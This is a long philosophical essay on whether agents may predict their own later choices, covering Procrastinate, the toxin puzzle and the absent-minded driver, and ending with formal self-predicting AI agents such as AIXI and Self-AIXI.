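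Schwenkler later came to think, with Bierson, that this answer is too restrictive. They argue that it forbids you to email your mother on the ground that you would probably stop trying to be polite on the phone. Their example may not show this, because if you have already decided not to hurt her, avoiding the phone looks much like avoiding the casino. But Procrastinate could then say that he has decided to help the book get a good review and is declining so that someone reliable will write one. Most concessions to one's own weakness serve some further aim, so what Marušić's distinction permits depends on which decision we take as already made.

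White replies to the charge of evasion. When you predict that you will be cruel on the phone, you do treat your conduct as something you can't settle now, because you expect to abandon any resolution you make today. But you don't deny that you will settle it later, or that you will be responsible for what you say. Likewise, an agent can be responsible for an act that fails Levi's test for options. White grants Marušić that an agent falls short of an ideal if she can't rely on herself to do what she concludes she should. He thinks she has to deal with this defect in her agency, and that it gives her no reason to ignore the evidence of it.

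Marušić also argues that relying on such evidence distorts the reasons for acting. He holds that it is irrational to intend to do something while believing there is a significant chance one won't. Someone who relies on her record therefore can't rationally intend to do what she would probably fail to do, however good the reasons for it. Marušić thinks she gives those reasons weight only to the extent that they help predict her behaviour.

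White answers with the example of Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. If he goes in, he will probably leave without confessing, but confessing may be important enough that he should go in anyway. Suppose he is 10% likely to confess, and that confessing has a value of 100, leaving without confessing a value of −1, and staying outside a value of 0. Going in then has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−1) = 9.1, so it is better than staying outside. The reasons for confessing affect what he should do even though he can't be confident of acting on them.

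Other predictions are evasions. White quotes David Enoch, who imagines telling someone that he ought to save a drowning child and getting the answer "but I'm not gonna". White thinks that what someone has most reason to do now can't depend on what he is willing to do now, because then reasons couldn't guide his choices. It can still depend on what he would be willing to do later. Levi draws a similar line between present and later choices, but White bases his on the role of reasons in guiding choices.

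### Profiting from one's own faults

White thinks that simply calculating expected values is too lenient. In his main example, a friend tells Pierre an embarrassing secret and expects him to keep it. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly tell this one eventually, so he tells it now, when it will make him popular with the people he is with. If he is right about himself, telling it now may well have the highest expected value. But most of us would think he has behaved badly, and White thinks this would be true even if he had told the secret to cheer someone up.

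White then changes the case so that Pierre expects that if he doesn't tell the secret now, he will tell it later, when it would do much more damage to his friend's reputation. White thinks this could justify telling it now. In both cases Pierre betrays a confidence because he expects to betray it anyway, so White needs to explain why Pierre is wrong only in the first.

His explanation compares three courses of action: the best one, a second best, and the worst, which is to start on the best and then fail. A reason for choosing the second best over the risk of the worst counts only if it isn't also a reason for preferring the second best to the best. Popularity is a reason to tell the secret now rather than later, but it is also a reason to tell it now rather than never, so it doesn't count. Protecting the friend's reputation does count, because keeping quiet would protect it even better.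 White calls this an "anti-opportunism constraint". It lets people limit the damage their faults will do, but not use those faults as an excuse to get what they would otherwise have had to give up.

White's rule can also change what Procrastinate should do. Suppose only 1 of the 4 points for declining comes from someone else's review of the book, and the other 3 come from escaping a tedious lunch with the editor, which he would have to attend if he accepted. Escaping the lunch is a reason to prefer declining even to accepting and writing, so White's rule excludes it. Accepting is still worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, but declining counts for only 1, so Procrastinate should accept. He would be justified in declining only if his credence in writing were below 0.1. The rule limits which benefits he may weigh against the risk of failing, but leaves his credence unchanged and lets him use it. We therefore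 can't apply the rule if we know only that declining is worth 4 in total. White notes that the rule would exclude nothing if all reasons came from a single value, such as total happiness.

White is less sure about Patty, a smoker who is trying to give up but keeps an almost full packet because she will probably start again, and keeping it would then save her $10. Her wish to save money doesn't conflict with giving up, so this isn't opportunism. But throwing the packet away would support her attempt, as setting the alarm supports Ruth's run. An expected value calculation may be enough to explain her mistake. If giving up is worth $5,000 to her and throwing the packet away makes her one percentage point more likely to succeed, the expected gain is $50 and the cost is at most $10. White is still inclined to think that Patty should put the best plan for succeeding ahead of saving money if she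 fails, even apart from the expected gain.

Schwenkler and Bierson doubt that opportunism explains what is wrong with the first Pierre. They describe Leanne, who has bet a friend $20 that she can keep a harmless secret until the end of the night. During the evening she gets a chance to improve her standing by telling it. If this is worth $5 to her and she is only 10% likely to last the night, keeping quiet is worth $2, and it seems fine for her to tell the secret. But that benefit is also a reason to prefer telling it now to keeping it all night, so by White's rule it shouldn't count.

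Schwenkler and Bierson think Pierre's case differs from Leanne's because he owes something to his friend, while she has only money at stake. Following Elizabeth Anscombe, they distinguish reasons, which concern good or bad results, from rules and duties, which exclude some acts from consideration. A chess player who has already moved her king can't castle, however much it would help her. In the same way, Pierre's duty excludes telling the secret for popularity, whether or not he will tell it later. Such duties can have exceptions when enough is at stake. Still, this view seems stricter than White's about the second Pierre, because Schwenkler and Bierson say that someone shouldn't steal a small thing to keep herself from stealing a larger one, and the second Pierre is doing something similar.

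They also argue that agents should treat their own weaknesses like other people's. Suppose someone offers you a well-paid job as a firefighter, and you are much less brave than the person who would take it if you declined. You would consider a lack of courage when advising someone else about the job, so you should consider your own. They object that Marušić rules this out, and that White does too if you are also slightly less fit than the other candidate. The example is a strong case for Levi's comparison between one's own later choices and other people's, because lives depend on getting the estimate right.

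Schwenkler and Bierson call the result for Procrastinate a moderate actualism. Before he accepts, he may decline on the grounds that he would probably not write the review. Once he has accepted, he has an obligation to the editor, and he may not drop the review on the grounds that he has found something more interesting that he is more likely to finish.

### When one's evidence and one's reasons conflict

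Hieronymi also thinks that Procrastinate should decline, but she traces his trouble to a conflict between his evidence and his reasons for acting, not to his reliance on a prediction. People who expect to act well rely on predictions too, and nobody objects. For example, a witness who is sure that she will tell the truth can treat this as a reason to take the stand. Procrastinate, however, has strong reasons to write the review and strong evidence that he won't. If he had conflicting evidence about a question of fact, he could suspend judgment, but he can't put off answering the editor forever.

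Hieronymi presented this paper to the Aristotelian Society in London in May 2026. Her handout for the talk, *Decision and Prediction* (2026), takes the same position as the April 2026 draft. The Society publishes final versions in its Proceedings, but this one does not seem to have appeared by the end of August 2026, so details of the argument may still change.

Hieronymi thinks the best response is to find a way to do what one has most reason to do. Procrastinate could raise the stakes by promising to forfeit something worth 1 to him if he doesn't finish. If this raised his credence in writing from 0.2 to 0.6, accepting would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, so he should accept. If he can't find anything that works, he should decline. Merely resolving harder would be irresponsible given what is at stake for others. Hieronymi contrasts him with Oedipus, who hears from an oracle that he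 will kill his father and can do little except try to resist. Oedipus never doubted his own resolve, and she thinks one can recommend resistance "only to the strong".

Even if the forfeit works, Hieronymi thinks something is still wrong, because Procrastinate is treating his later decision as one he can't simply count on himself to make well. She regards this as ordinary weakness of will rather than bad faith. Bad faith, in the sense she takes from Jean-Paul Sartre, requires some pretence, for instance that the prediction settles the matter and leaves him nothing to decide.

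Hieronymi thinks that calling the review difficult misses the problem, because writing it might be the easiest way for Procrastinate to get what he wants if he could rely on himself. She agrees with Marušić that evidence of weakness can show how hard an act will be, but thinks it can also support a prediction. On Pierre, she agrees with most of what White says but disagrees about where the fault lies. The second Pierre also treats his weakness as a reason to tell the secret, and he seems to do nothing wrong. The first acts on a wish to be popular, which he already considers a poor reason for betraying his friend.

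She admits that she may still owe Marušić an answer about how someone can sincerely promise or resolve to do what she expects not to do. The difficulty affects Procrastinate if his credence in writing is 0.45. Accepting is then worth 4.5, which is more than 4, so expected value favors accepting. But accepting normally means telling the editor that he will write the review, and he thinks he probably won't. Schwenkler and Bierson say that their argument doesn't conflict with Marušić's claim that a sincere promise is incompatible with believing that one won't keep it. Procrastinate could avoid an insincere promise by telling the editor that he finishes fewer than half of the reviews he takes on, and letting her decide whether to risk it. That requires him to treat his record as evidence of what he will do.

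## What separates a present choice from a later one

When Procrastinate warns the editor that he seldom finishes reviews, he relies on a distinction between accepting a review now and writing it later. That distinction has caused little trouble so far. Procrastinate may accept a review a month before he would write it, and Ruth sets her alarm the night before her run. In other cases the gap is a few minutes or a fraction of a second, and it isn't obvious whether the agent faces two choices or one.

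Levi distinguishes present choices from later ones by what the agent can control now, and Spohn by whether she will decide again before she acts. Work on forgetful decision makers suggests two more tests: whether she learns or forgets anything between the choices, and whether she reaches each by separate reasoning. Ruth's run is a later choice by all four tests, but they give different results in some unusual cases.

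### Control

Levi's test is whether Ruth fully believes that she will carry out an act if she chooses it. So if her phone is about to fail and she doesn't suspect it, setting the alarm is still an option for her.

Full belief is a demanding requirement. Suppose Ruth became so reliable that she ran on 999 of every 1,000 mornings after resolving to. The one exception would still make the run a later choice. But she probably has about as much doubt about whether her phone will work, and if that doubt counts too, she has hardly any options except trying to do things. Levi can reasonably reply that people take many things for granted when they decide, including that their phones will work. Even so, the test includes no rule for which small doubts Ruth may ignore, so it gives no basis for ignoring the one about the phone and not the one about the run.

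Sobel also pointed out that when people are making a decision, it matters how likely they are to carry it out. Rabinowicz answers that defenders of the strong thesis would agree. They think a person can't predict the choice she is making, but can predict whether she will carry it out. So if Ruth lies in bed wondering whether to resolve to run, resolving is her option and running is a possible result. She may have a credence that she will run given that she resolves to, but none that she will resolve to.

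Levi's test gives a stranger result in Hieronymi's example of a woman who pays neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to go for a walk at 7:30. Suppose she is completely certain that they will succeed. Then, on the evening before, "pay them and walk tomorrow" passes the test, because choosing it guarantees the walk. She will still decide in the morning to walk, perhaps after some reluctance, but the test allows the guarantee to work through a later decision of hers.

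### Deciding tonight and acting tomorrow

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) separates the decision from the act in another way. One evening a scientist offers Ruth $10,000 if, by midnight, she has formed the intention to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but have no lasting effects. A device called a cerebroscope reads her intention, and the payment depends only on its reading, so she doesn't need to drink the toxin to get the money. By noon the reading will be over, and she will have no reason to drink. The puzzle is how she can intend to drink if she can see that tonight.

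Spohn thinks decision theorists have trouble with such cases because they use "decision node" for the point at which someone acts. His reflexive decision graphs instead use a square for an act and a triangle for the agent's decision situation. A circle stands for an event that she doesn't directly control, and arrows run from causes to effects.

He draws the toxin puzzle in two ways. In one graph, Ruth makes up her mind only when she is in front of the glass. The triangle for her decision comes after the device's reading, and its only arrow leads to the drinking. If a few hours of sickness are as bad for her as losing $500, drinking then leaves her $500 worse off whatever the device found, so she won't drink. In the other graph, she makes up her mind before midnight. The triangle now has arrows to both the reading and the drinking, because her decision causes both. Deciding to drink is worth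 10,000 − 500 = $9,500 to her and deciding not to drink is worth nothing, so she should decide to drink, and at noon she should drink without reconsidering.

The two graphs also differ in what she may predict tonight, although the act takes place at noon in both. If she will decide at noon, drinking is a later choice. Spohn's agent expects to be rational, so she gives drinking probability 0 and expects no money. If she is deciding tonight, drinking is part of what she is deciding, so it has no probability. The payment has none either, because it depends on what she decides.

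An ordinary decision model has no triangles, so Spohn removes the triangle from the early graph. The model still has to show that the reading and the drinking go together. He can't draw an arrow from the reading to the drinking, because a model that gives acts no probabilities can't show them as effects of anything, so he draws it from the drinking at noon to the reading at midnight. The arrow means only that the two had a common cause, not that the drinking caused the earlier reading. Given that Ruth drinks, the device will have found the intention, so the usual calculation of expected utility recommends drinking.

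Spohn denies that every decision must come immediately before its act. He often goes to bed with a plan that he simply carries out the next morning, and people settle their holidays months ahead. So if Ruth can really decide tonight to run tomorrow, the run is part of tonight's choice, and while she is deciding she shouldn't have a credence about whether she will run.

But he sets a high standard for having decided. Someone who has decided must intend not to reconsider, and must not even think that they might. He imagines a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and two weeks later decides, for good reasons, not to. An onlooker can say that she made two decisions about the same wedding, but she can't have seen it that way when she promised. If she had expected to decide again, her promise would not have expressed a decision.

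Ruth's record makes this standard hard for her to meet. If she resolved to run on each of the last ten evenings and ran on eight of the mornings, she probably reopened the question on the other two, and she can hardly rule out doing so again. By Spohn's standard, she hasn't decided tonight to run tomorrow, however determined she feels. The run remains a later choice, with a credence of about 0.8. Someone who had never gone back on a resolution might be able to decide tonight. So Ruth has to predict whether she will change her mind before she can tell whether she may predict the run, and she can't learn from the graphs how likely she is to reconsider.

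In most cases Levi's test agrees with Spohn's. If Ruth is sure that she won't reconsider and that nothing will stop her from drinking, then choosing tonight to drink guarantees that she will, and drinking passes both tests. The tests disagree if she has decided to drink but could still fail. Spohn admits that her throat may revolt, and if she thinks it might, drinking isn't one of her options on Levi's account, though trying to drink is. In the neuroscientists' case, the walk passes Levi's test because it is certain, but fails Spohn's because the woman will make a new decision about it.

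The puzzle shows that deciding early would benefit Ruth, but not that a rational person can do it. At noon, drinking from the glass can only make her ill, so the rule that favored deciding early will favor putting the glass down. Theorists of sequential choice distinguish sophisticated choosers, who predict what they will want later and plan around it, from resolute choosers, who carry out a plan even when they would now prefer something else. Spohn's method for choosing strategies has elements of both. He says he doesn't know the correct general rule and thinks nobody does. So one can accept his point that decisions and acts may be far apart and still doubt that Ruth can make this decision.

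Spohn's treatment of Newcomb's problem raises a different doubt. The agent learns of the two boxes only when she is standing in front of them, so it seems that she must be deciding then. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, and that she finds this out by deliberating. He compares this with the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people hold without ever having thought about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. If he is right, though, some of what feels like choosing is discovering a choice one has already made. Suppose Ruth weighs the run at six and finds that she was committed to it all along. Then running isn't a present choice, and the thesis gives her no reason to avoid predicting it, but she couldn't know this until she had finished deliberating.

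### Learning and forgetting in between

Ruth usually waits until morning to decide whether to run, because by then she will know whether it is raining. Suppose a dry run is worth 10 to her, a wet run −5 and staying in bed 0, and the chance of rain is 0.4. If she decides tonight to run regardless of the weather, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If she waits, it is 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will stay in bed if it rains. This suggests that a choice is later if the agent will have learned something relevant by the time she makes it.

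However, deciding tonight to run if it's dry and otherwise stay in bed is also worth 6. In the morning she only has to look out of the window and do what she decided. New information gives her a reason to leave part of the matter open, but a conditional decision can settle in advance how she will respond to it.

A later choice doesn't require new information either. Procrastinate may learn nothing about the book, the editor or himself between accepting the review and putting it off. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) states, as a minimal principle of rationality, that someone who has chosen the best plan need not check it again when the time comes to act, unless her information or preferences have changed. This is plausible as a principle about what she needs to do, but it doesn't settle whether she will in fact decide again,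 which is what Procrastinate has to worry about.

A test based on new information conflicts with Spohn's test in the toxin puzzle. Suppose the scientist pays Ruth at eight in the morning. By noon she knows that the money is hers. This information is new and highly relevant, so drinking is a later choice under the first test. On Spohn's account, if she had really decided to drink before midnight, the payment changes nothing, and she drinks.

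Forgetting forces someone to choose again only if she forgets the decision itself. If Ruth forgets overnight that she resolved to run, she will have to decide from the beginning. The forgotten bet used the same idea to keep a bet from influencing a later act. But if she forgets only her reasons, she can still act on her decision without making another. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, describe someone in this position, who gets a report too detailed to memorise and remembers only what she concluded from it. Forgetting can also tie two choices more closely together, as it does in the case of the absent-minded driver.

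### A driver who can't tell the exits apart

A man in a bar late at night is planning his drive home. He has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he can't turn back and will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. He knows that the exits will look the same to him and that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed another. Piccione and Rubinstein add that the problem needn't be his memory. A driver at the seventeenth exit may remember every junction perfectly and still be unable to work out which one he has reached.

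He has to treat the two exits alike, so he can't plan to pass the first and take the second. Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1, so he plans to continue. Later he reaches an exit. Since his plan takes him past both, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving the highway now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets at the motel. He now has a reason to change his plan, even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect and still wants what he wanted in the bar.

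The driver can do better by leaving it to chance. Suppose he continues with probability *p* at each exit. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, which has probability *p*². In the bar, this plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

A coin toss, with *p* = 1/2, gives him 1.25. The best value is *p* = 2/3, where the slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero, and it gives him 4/3. He could roll a die at each exit and continue on any number up to four.

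In Spohn's terms, the driver makes one decision in the bar that covers two acts, and at the exits he only has to carry it out. But if he thinks again at an exit, he is making a new choice, and he has to know how much it includes. Piccione and Rubinstein first let him suppose that whatever probability he picks now will also apply at any later exit. He has to estimate where he is. On a plan with *p* = 2/3 he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so his credence that this is the first should be 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6. The value of *p* is then

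0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*p*)

His expected payoff is greatest at *p* = 1/3, where it is 1.8. Keeping to 2/3 gives only 1.6, so he again wants to abandon his plan. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9. Evaluated at the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he expects from his original plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that the driver can determine what he does only at the exit where he is. They add that any reasoning that applies at one exit must also apply at the other, and that he knows this. So he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed, work out what is best at his current exit, and accept the answer only if it is the same for both.

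Let *q* be the fixed probability that he continues at the other exit. His credence that he is at the first exit is 1/(1 + *q*), and that he is at the second, *q*/(1 + *q*). If this is the first exit, continuing with probability *p* is worth *p*(4 − 3*q*), because he may still get home at the next one. If it is the second, it is worth 4 − 3*p*. The weighted average is

[*p*(4 − 3*q*) + *q*(4 − 3*p*)] / (1 + *q*) = [4*q* + *p*(4 − 6*q*)] / (1 + *q*)

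His best choice here depends on the sign of 4 − 6*q*. If *q* is 1/2, it is positive, so he should continue for certain, but then he would also continue for certain at the other exit, and *q* would not be 1/2. If *q* is 0.8, it is negative, so he should exit for certain, and *q* would not be 0.8. The conflict disappears only at *q* = 2/3. His expected payoff is then 1.6 whatever *p* is, so he has no reason to depart from 2/3, which is the plan he made in the bar. A companion paper, *The Forgetful Passenger*, states that, in general, the optimal decision at the planning stage is also optimal when he acts.

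At *q* = 2/3, however, every value of *p* is equally good. If the driver holds his behaviour at the other exit fixed, he has no reason to continue with probability 2/3 rather than, say, 1/10. He arrives at 2/3 only by adding that he will do the same at both exits. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why he should treat a change in what he does now as no evidence about what he does at the other exit, when his circumstances there will be identical. They object similarly to Itzhak Gilboa's approach, which treats the driver as two agents, equally likely to come first, each taking the other's behaviour as given. Two real agents could settle into a pattern where one always exits and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. The driver can't do that, because he reasons the same way at both exits.

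This makes the case hard for Levi's permission. By the test of control, what the driver does at the other exit isn't among his present options, so he should be free to predict it. But any credence about the other exit is also a credence about this one, as Rabinowicz noted, and the strong thesis rules that out. Aumann and colleagues' method doesn't strictly require such a credence, since the driver can try out values of *q* as suppositions. But once he has found the only value that works, he knows what he will do here before he has decided.

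Conditional credences give a defender of the thesis another reply. If a driver who can't randomise continues here, he also continues at the other exit and ends up at the motel with 1. If he exits here, he would also have exited at the first exit, so this is the first, and he gets 0. He should therefore continue, as he planned, and he can conclude this without estimating how likely he is to continue. Levi evaluates options this way, by the probability of their results given each option. Causal decision theorists would object that exiting here doesn't make this the first exit.

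The method works less well with a die. Suppose the driver assumes that whatever *p* he considers for this exit also applies to the other. Then *q* equals *p* in the last formula, and the value is 2(4*p* − 3*p*²)/(1 + *p*). This peaks at about 1.67 when *p* is about 0.53, compared with 1.6 at 2/3. From the bar, though, a plan with *p* = 0.53 is worth only about 1.28. Under the conditional method, he therefore keeps the simple plan but not the best random one, at least if he estimates where he is by how often he would reach each exit. There are other ways to make that estimate. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, combines two of them with evidential and causal decision theory and finds that each of the four combinations gives a different solution.

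What the driver should do depends on how much his present choice covers. If it covers this exit alone, he continues with probability 2/3. If it also covers any exit still to come, the only stable answer is 4/9. If it counts as evidence about the other exit, wherever that is, the answer is about 0.53. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that decision theory can show that any one of these descriptions is right, and standard decision trees don't show which applies.

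### The last fifth of a second

None of these tests depends on clock time. A decision in January may settle what someone does in August, while the driver may face a new choice a few minutes after the last one. More time between two choices gives the agent more opportunity to learn something, forget something or lose her nerve, but a long gap alone doesn't make a choice count as a later one.

Experiments on cancelling a movement help to show what separates a present choice from a later one. In the last second or so before a spontaneous movement, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity, the readiness potential, builds up. In *The Point of No Return in Vetoing Self-Initiated Movements* (2016), Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues had people play a game against a computer, in which they tried to earn points by pressing a button at moments of their own choosing. The researchers had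 trained the computer to detect the readiness potential as it developed and show a stop signal, after which the players had to hold back. The players could still cancel a movement after the potential had begun, but only if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started.

So a person can start preparing to press a button and then not press it, all within a second. If cancelling is a new decision, there can be two choices within that second by Spohn's test. Between the point of no return and the start of the movement, the person only carries out what they have already decided. The 200-millisecond figure may be too large for a change of mind without an outside signal, because it includes the time players needed to notice the signal and react. The players also may not have decided yet when the readiness potential began, in which case holding back was part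 of their first decision.

We can't directly infer from the result what the players' options were, because Levi's test and Spohn's both depend on how the agent sees her situation. Someone who presses a lift button takes for granted that she will press it once she chooses to, so pressing is an option for her, even though she could have stopped half a second earlier. The players knew that a stop signal might appear at any moment, so they couldn't be certain that they would press if they chose to, only that they would press unless they saw the signal. On Levi's test, their option was therefore "press unless the signal comes", not simply "press". The movement takes just as long in both cases, so the difference lies in what the person expects might intervene.

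### Which test the arguments support

The reasons for the thesis offer one way to choose among the tests. Spohn's argument that the credences have no role and Levi's argument about empty rules both cover whatever the agent can settle by comparing her options. If a woman is certain that paying the neuroscientists will make her walk, she can settle the walk tonight by comparing "pay and walk" with "don't pay", even though she will decide again at 7:30 in the morning. Both arguments therefore support the test of control, and under them a new decision matters only if it might turn out differently.

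New information and forgetting matter for the same reason. They can leave Ruth unsure tonight what she will do tomorrow, but so can a weak will. If she is certain despite new information or forgetting, neither changes how the arguments apply to her later choice.

Separate reasoning bears on whether a choice can be predicted outright, not on whether it is a later one. The driver can't settle what he does at the other exit by choosing here, so that act isn't one of his present options. He still can't have an outright credence about it, because its probability depends on his present choice. Ruth can't have one about her run for the same reason while she is deciding whether to set the alarm. Her alarm would help to cause the run, whereas nothing the driver does here affects the other exit. The dependence in his case comes entirely from his knowing that he thinks the same way at both exits. A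 choice can therefore be later by Levi's test even though the agent can't predict it outright.

So some disagreements among the tests make little difference to what an agent may predict. While the woman is deciding whether to pay the neuroscientists, she can have no outright credence in the walk under the strong thesis, because the walk depends on the payment. This is true whether the walk is a present choice or a later one. Once she has paid, she may be certain that she will walk. In the toxin puzzle, the classification changes both what Ruth may believe and what she should do. If drinking is a later choice, she can be sure tonight that she won't drink, and she should expect no money. If it is part of tonight's choice, she has no credence in drinking, and she should decide to drink.

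## Formal models of agents that predict their own actions

In a mathematical model of an artificial agent, the formula for the agent's choice shows directly which acts the agent is choosing and which it can only predict. Establishing this for Ruth and the absent-minded driver took some argument.

In most such models, an agent takes an action at each step, and its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history, written *h*, is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. The agent's policy maps each history to an action or to probabilities of actions. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually giving later rewards less weight.

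### Planning later actions and forecasting them

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised planning agent. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers all computable environments, gives simpler ones more weight at the start, and shifts weight towards those that predict its percepts well. It then takes the action with the highest expected value, assuming it will also take the best action at every later step given what it has observed by then. No real computer could finish this calculation, so theorists use AIXI mainly as a standard for judging other agents.

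AIXI assigns no probabilities to its own actions, present or later. It treats them only as inputs to the environment, although *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an early account of AIXI, mentions that one could treat them as random variables too. In Ruth's place, AIXI would assume that it will run in the morning whatever it does tonight. It would therefore leave the alarm off, for a value of 10 instead of 9, but Ruth can't rely on herself to carry out that plan.

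*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example where this assumption does lasting harm. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. A robot built like AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. It could never learn that it misbehaves there, because it plans its later actions instead of predicting them.

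*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent, Self-AIXI, that predicts its own actions. It does so to reduce the need for planning, not to deal with weakness of will. Planning far ahead takes a lot of computation, and an agent that plans has to start again after every new observation. Game-playing programs such as MuZero reduce this computation by training a model to predict which moves their search will choose. Self-AIXI relies on this kind of prediction as much as possible.

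Like AIXI, it has a weighted mixture of possible environments, written ξ. It also has a weighted mixture of policies it might be following, written ζ, which is its model of itself. Whenever it acts, it gives more weight to the policies that made that action likely. Its rule of choice is

π_S(*h*) = argmax_a Q_ξ^ζ(*h*, *a*)

Q_ξ^ζ(*h*, *a*) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* now and its later actions follow its self-model. "Argmax" picks the action with the highest expected total, maximising only over the present action. If Ruth's chances of running are 70% with the alarm and 20% without it, as they were originally, the calculation is the same as her first one. Setting the alarm has an expected reward of 6 and leaving it off has 2, so she sets it under this rule.

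AIXI and Self-AIXI differ in how they treat their own later actions, much as Spohn and Levi do. AIXI, like Spohn's agent, expects to be rational later. Self-AIXI forecasts its later actions from its past behavior, as Levi allows an agent to do.

### A probability that the choice doesn't use

Self-AIXI's self-model also assigns a probability to the action it is about to take. For the action *a* at the current step, Catt and colleagues define it as

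ζ(*a*|*h*) = Σ_π ω(π|*h*) × π(*a*|*h*)

where ω(π|*h*) is the weight of policy π after history *h*.

Suppose Ruth's self-model contains only two policies, with equal weight. Under the diligent policy, she sets the alarm on 90% of evenings and runs on 90% of mornings. Under the lazy one, she sets it on 30% of evenings and runs on 10% of mornings. Under either policy, whether she runs doesn't depend on whether she set the alarm. The self-model therefore assigns a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 to her setting the alarm tonight.

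The agent doesn't weigh its options by this number when it maximises. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) make this explicit in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, where they write out the value of an action so that ζ applies only from the next step on. The 0.6 would help to calculate how much the evening is worth before Ruth chooses, which is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. Catt and colleagues use averages of this kind in their proofs, but the agent just takes the option worth 6.

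The probabilities of Ruth's present options, 0.6 for setting the alarm and 0.4 for leaving it off, enter the calculation only as divisors. Setting the alarm is evidence that she is following the diligent policy, so the weight of that policy rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75. Her probability of running is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If she leaves the alarm off, the weight of the diligent policy falls to 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.125, and her probability of running is 0.2. She still chooses by these two conditional probabilities of running, 0.7 and 0.2.

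Self-AIXI assigns its own actions the probabilities that the strong thesis forbids, but it doesn't use them to rank its options. This conflicts with the strong thesis but fits Spohn's argument that such credences play no role in choosing, and Levi's later position that they are possible but useless. The probabilities do have a use outside the choice, because the self-model learns by comparing the probability it gave an action with what the agent then did. Levi could answer that the agent needs the probability for this only after it has acted.

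Wyeth and colleagues found a slip in one of the 2023 paper's equations for the value of an action. The equation uses the weights the policies had before the action, so Ruth would learn nothing about herself from setting the alarm and would be 50% likely to run either way. Setting the alarm would be worth 5 − 1 = 4 and leaving it off 5, so she should leave it off. Wyeth and colleagues think this is probably not the intended definition, and point out that it would turn Self-AIXI from an evidential decision theorist, who asks how good the results are likely to be given each option, into something like a causal one. A causal decision theorist would agree that Ruth should leave the alarm off and save herself the lost sleep, since in this version of the story it doesn't help to get her out of bed. On either reading, her probability of setting the alarm doesn't count for or against setting it.

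### Whether the agent can trust itself

Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI in expectation. They also compared simplified versions of the two agents in five environments. The self-predicting agent did better in three and equally well in the other two.

The theorem assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those in its self-model, but Catt and colleagues leave the construction of such a set of policies to later work. The set is hard to construct because the policy depends on the self-model, so adding the policy to the self-model changes the policy. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device.

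The theorem also needs the agent to be "sensible off-policy", a technical condition on what it expects after actions it doesn't usually take. Wyeth thinks this more or less assumes the conclusion, and gives an example where it fails. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Arriving is worth 10, staying put 5 and drowning 0. AIXI assumes it will swim, so it jumps. If Self-AIXI's self-model gives swimming a probability of only 0.4, jumping has an expected value of 4, so it stays put and never finds out that it would have swum.

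This problem concerns only a later choice, and the agent's wrong forecast of that choice keeps the agent from ever getting better evidence. Procrastinate could be in the same position if he declined every invitation because of two bad years long ago. Wyeth proposed a theorem with a clearer condition, that the agent be nearly certain it will follow its own rule, but has since marked the theorem as broken.

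*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also finds the assumptions of the 2023 proof unjustified, and suggests making Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. It offers a proof, without those assumptions, that this version of Self-AIXI comes close to the best possible performance in the long run. An agent that sometimes acts at random will eventually jump in and see what it does next. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) likewise notes that Self-AIXI has to explore enough to learn how the world works.

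An agent that planned all its later actions would not need any of this, since it would assume that it will swim. But it would also assume that it will behave in the radioactive room. Wyeth suspects that this trade-off is unavoidable, and it seems to be the same one that divides Marušić from those who tell Professor Procrastinate to decline.

### Agents that include themselves in the world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment, so its own actions give it no evidence about what anyone else will do. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) remove this separation in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents have a single mixture, ρ, of possible "universes", each describing the agent and its environment together. From ρ they derive a self-model, which gives the probability of the agent's next action, and an environment model,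 which gives the probability of the next percept after that action.

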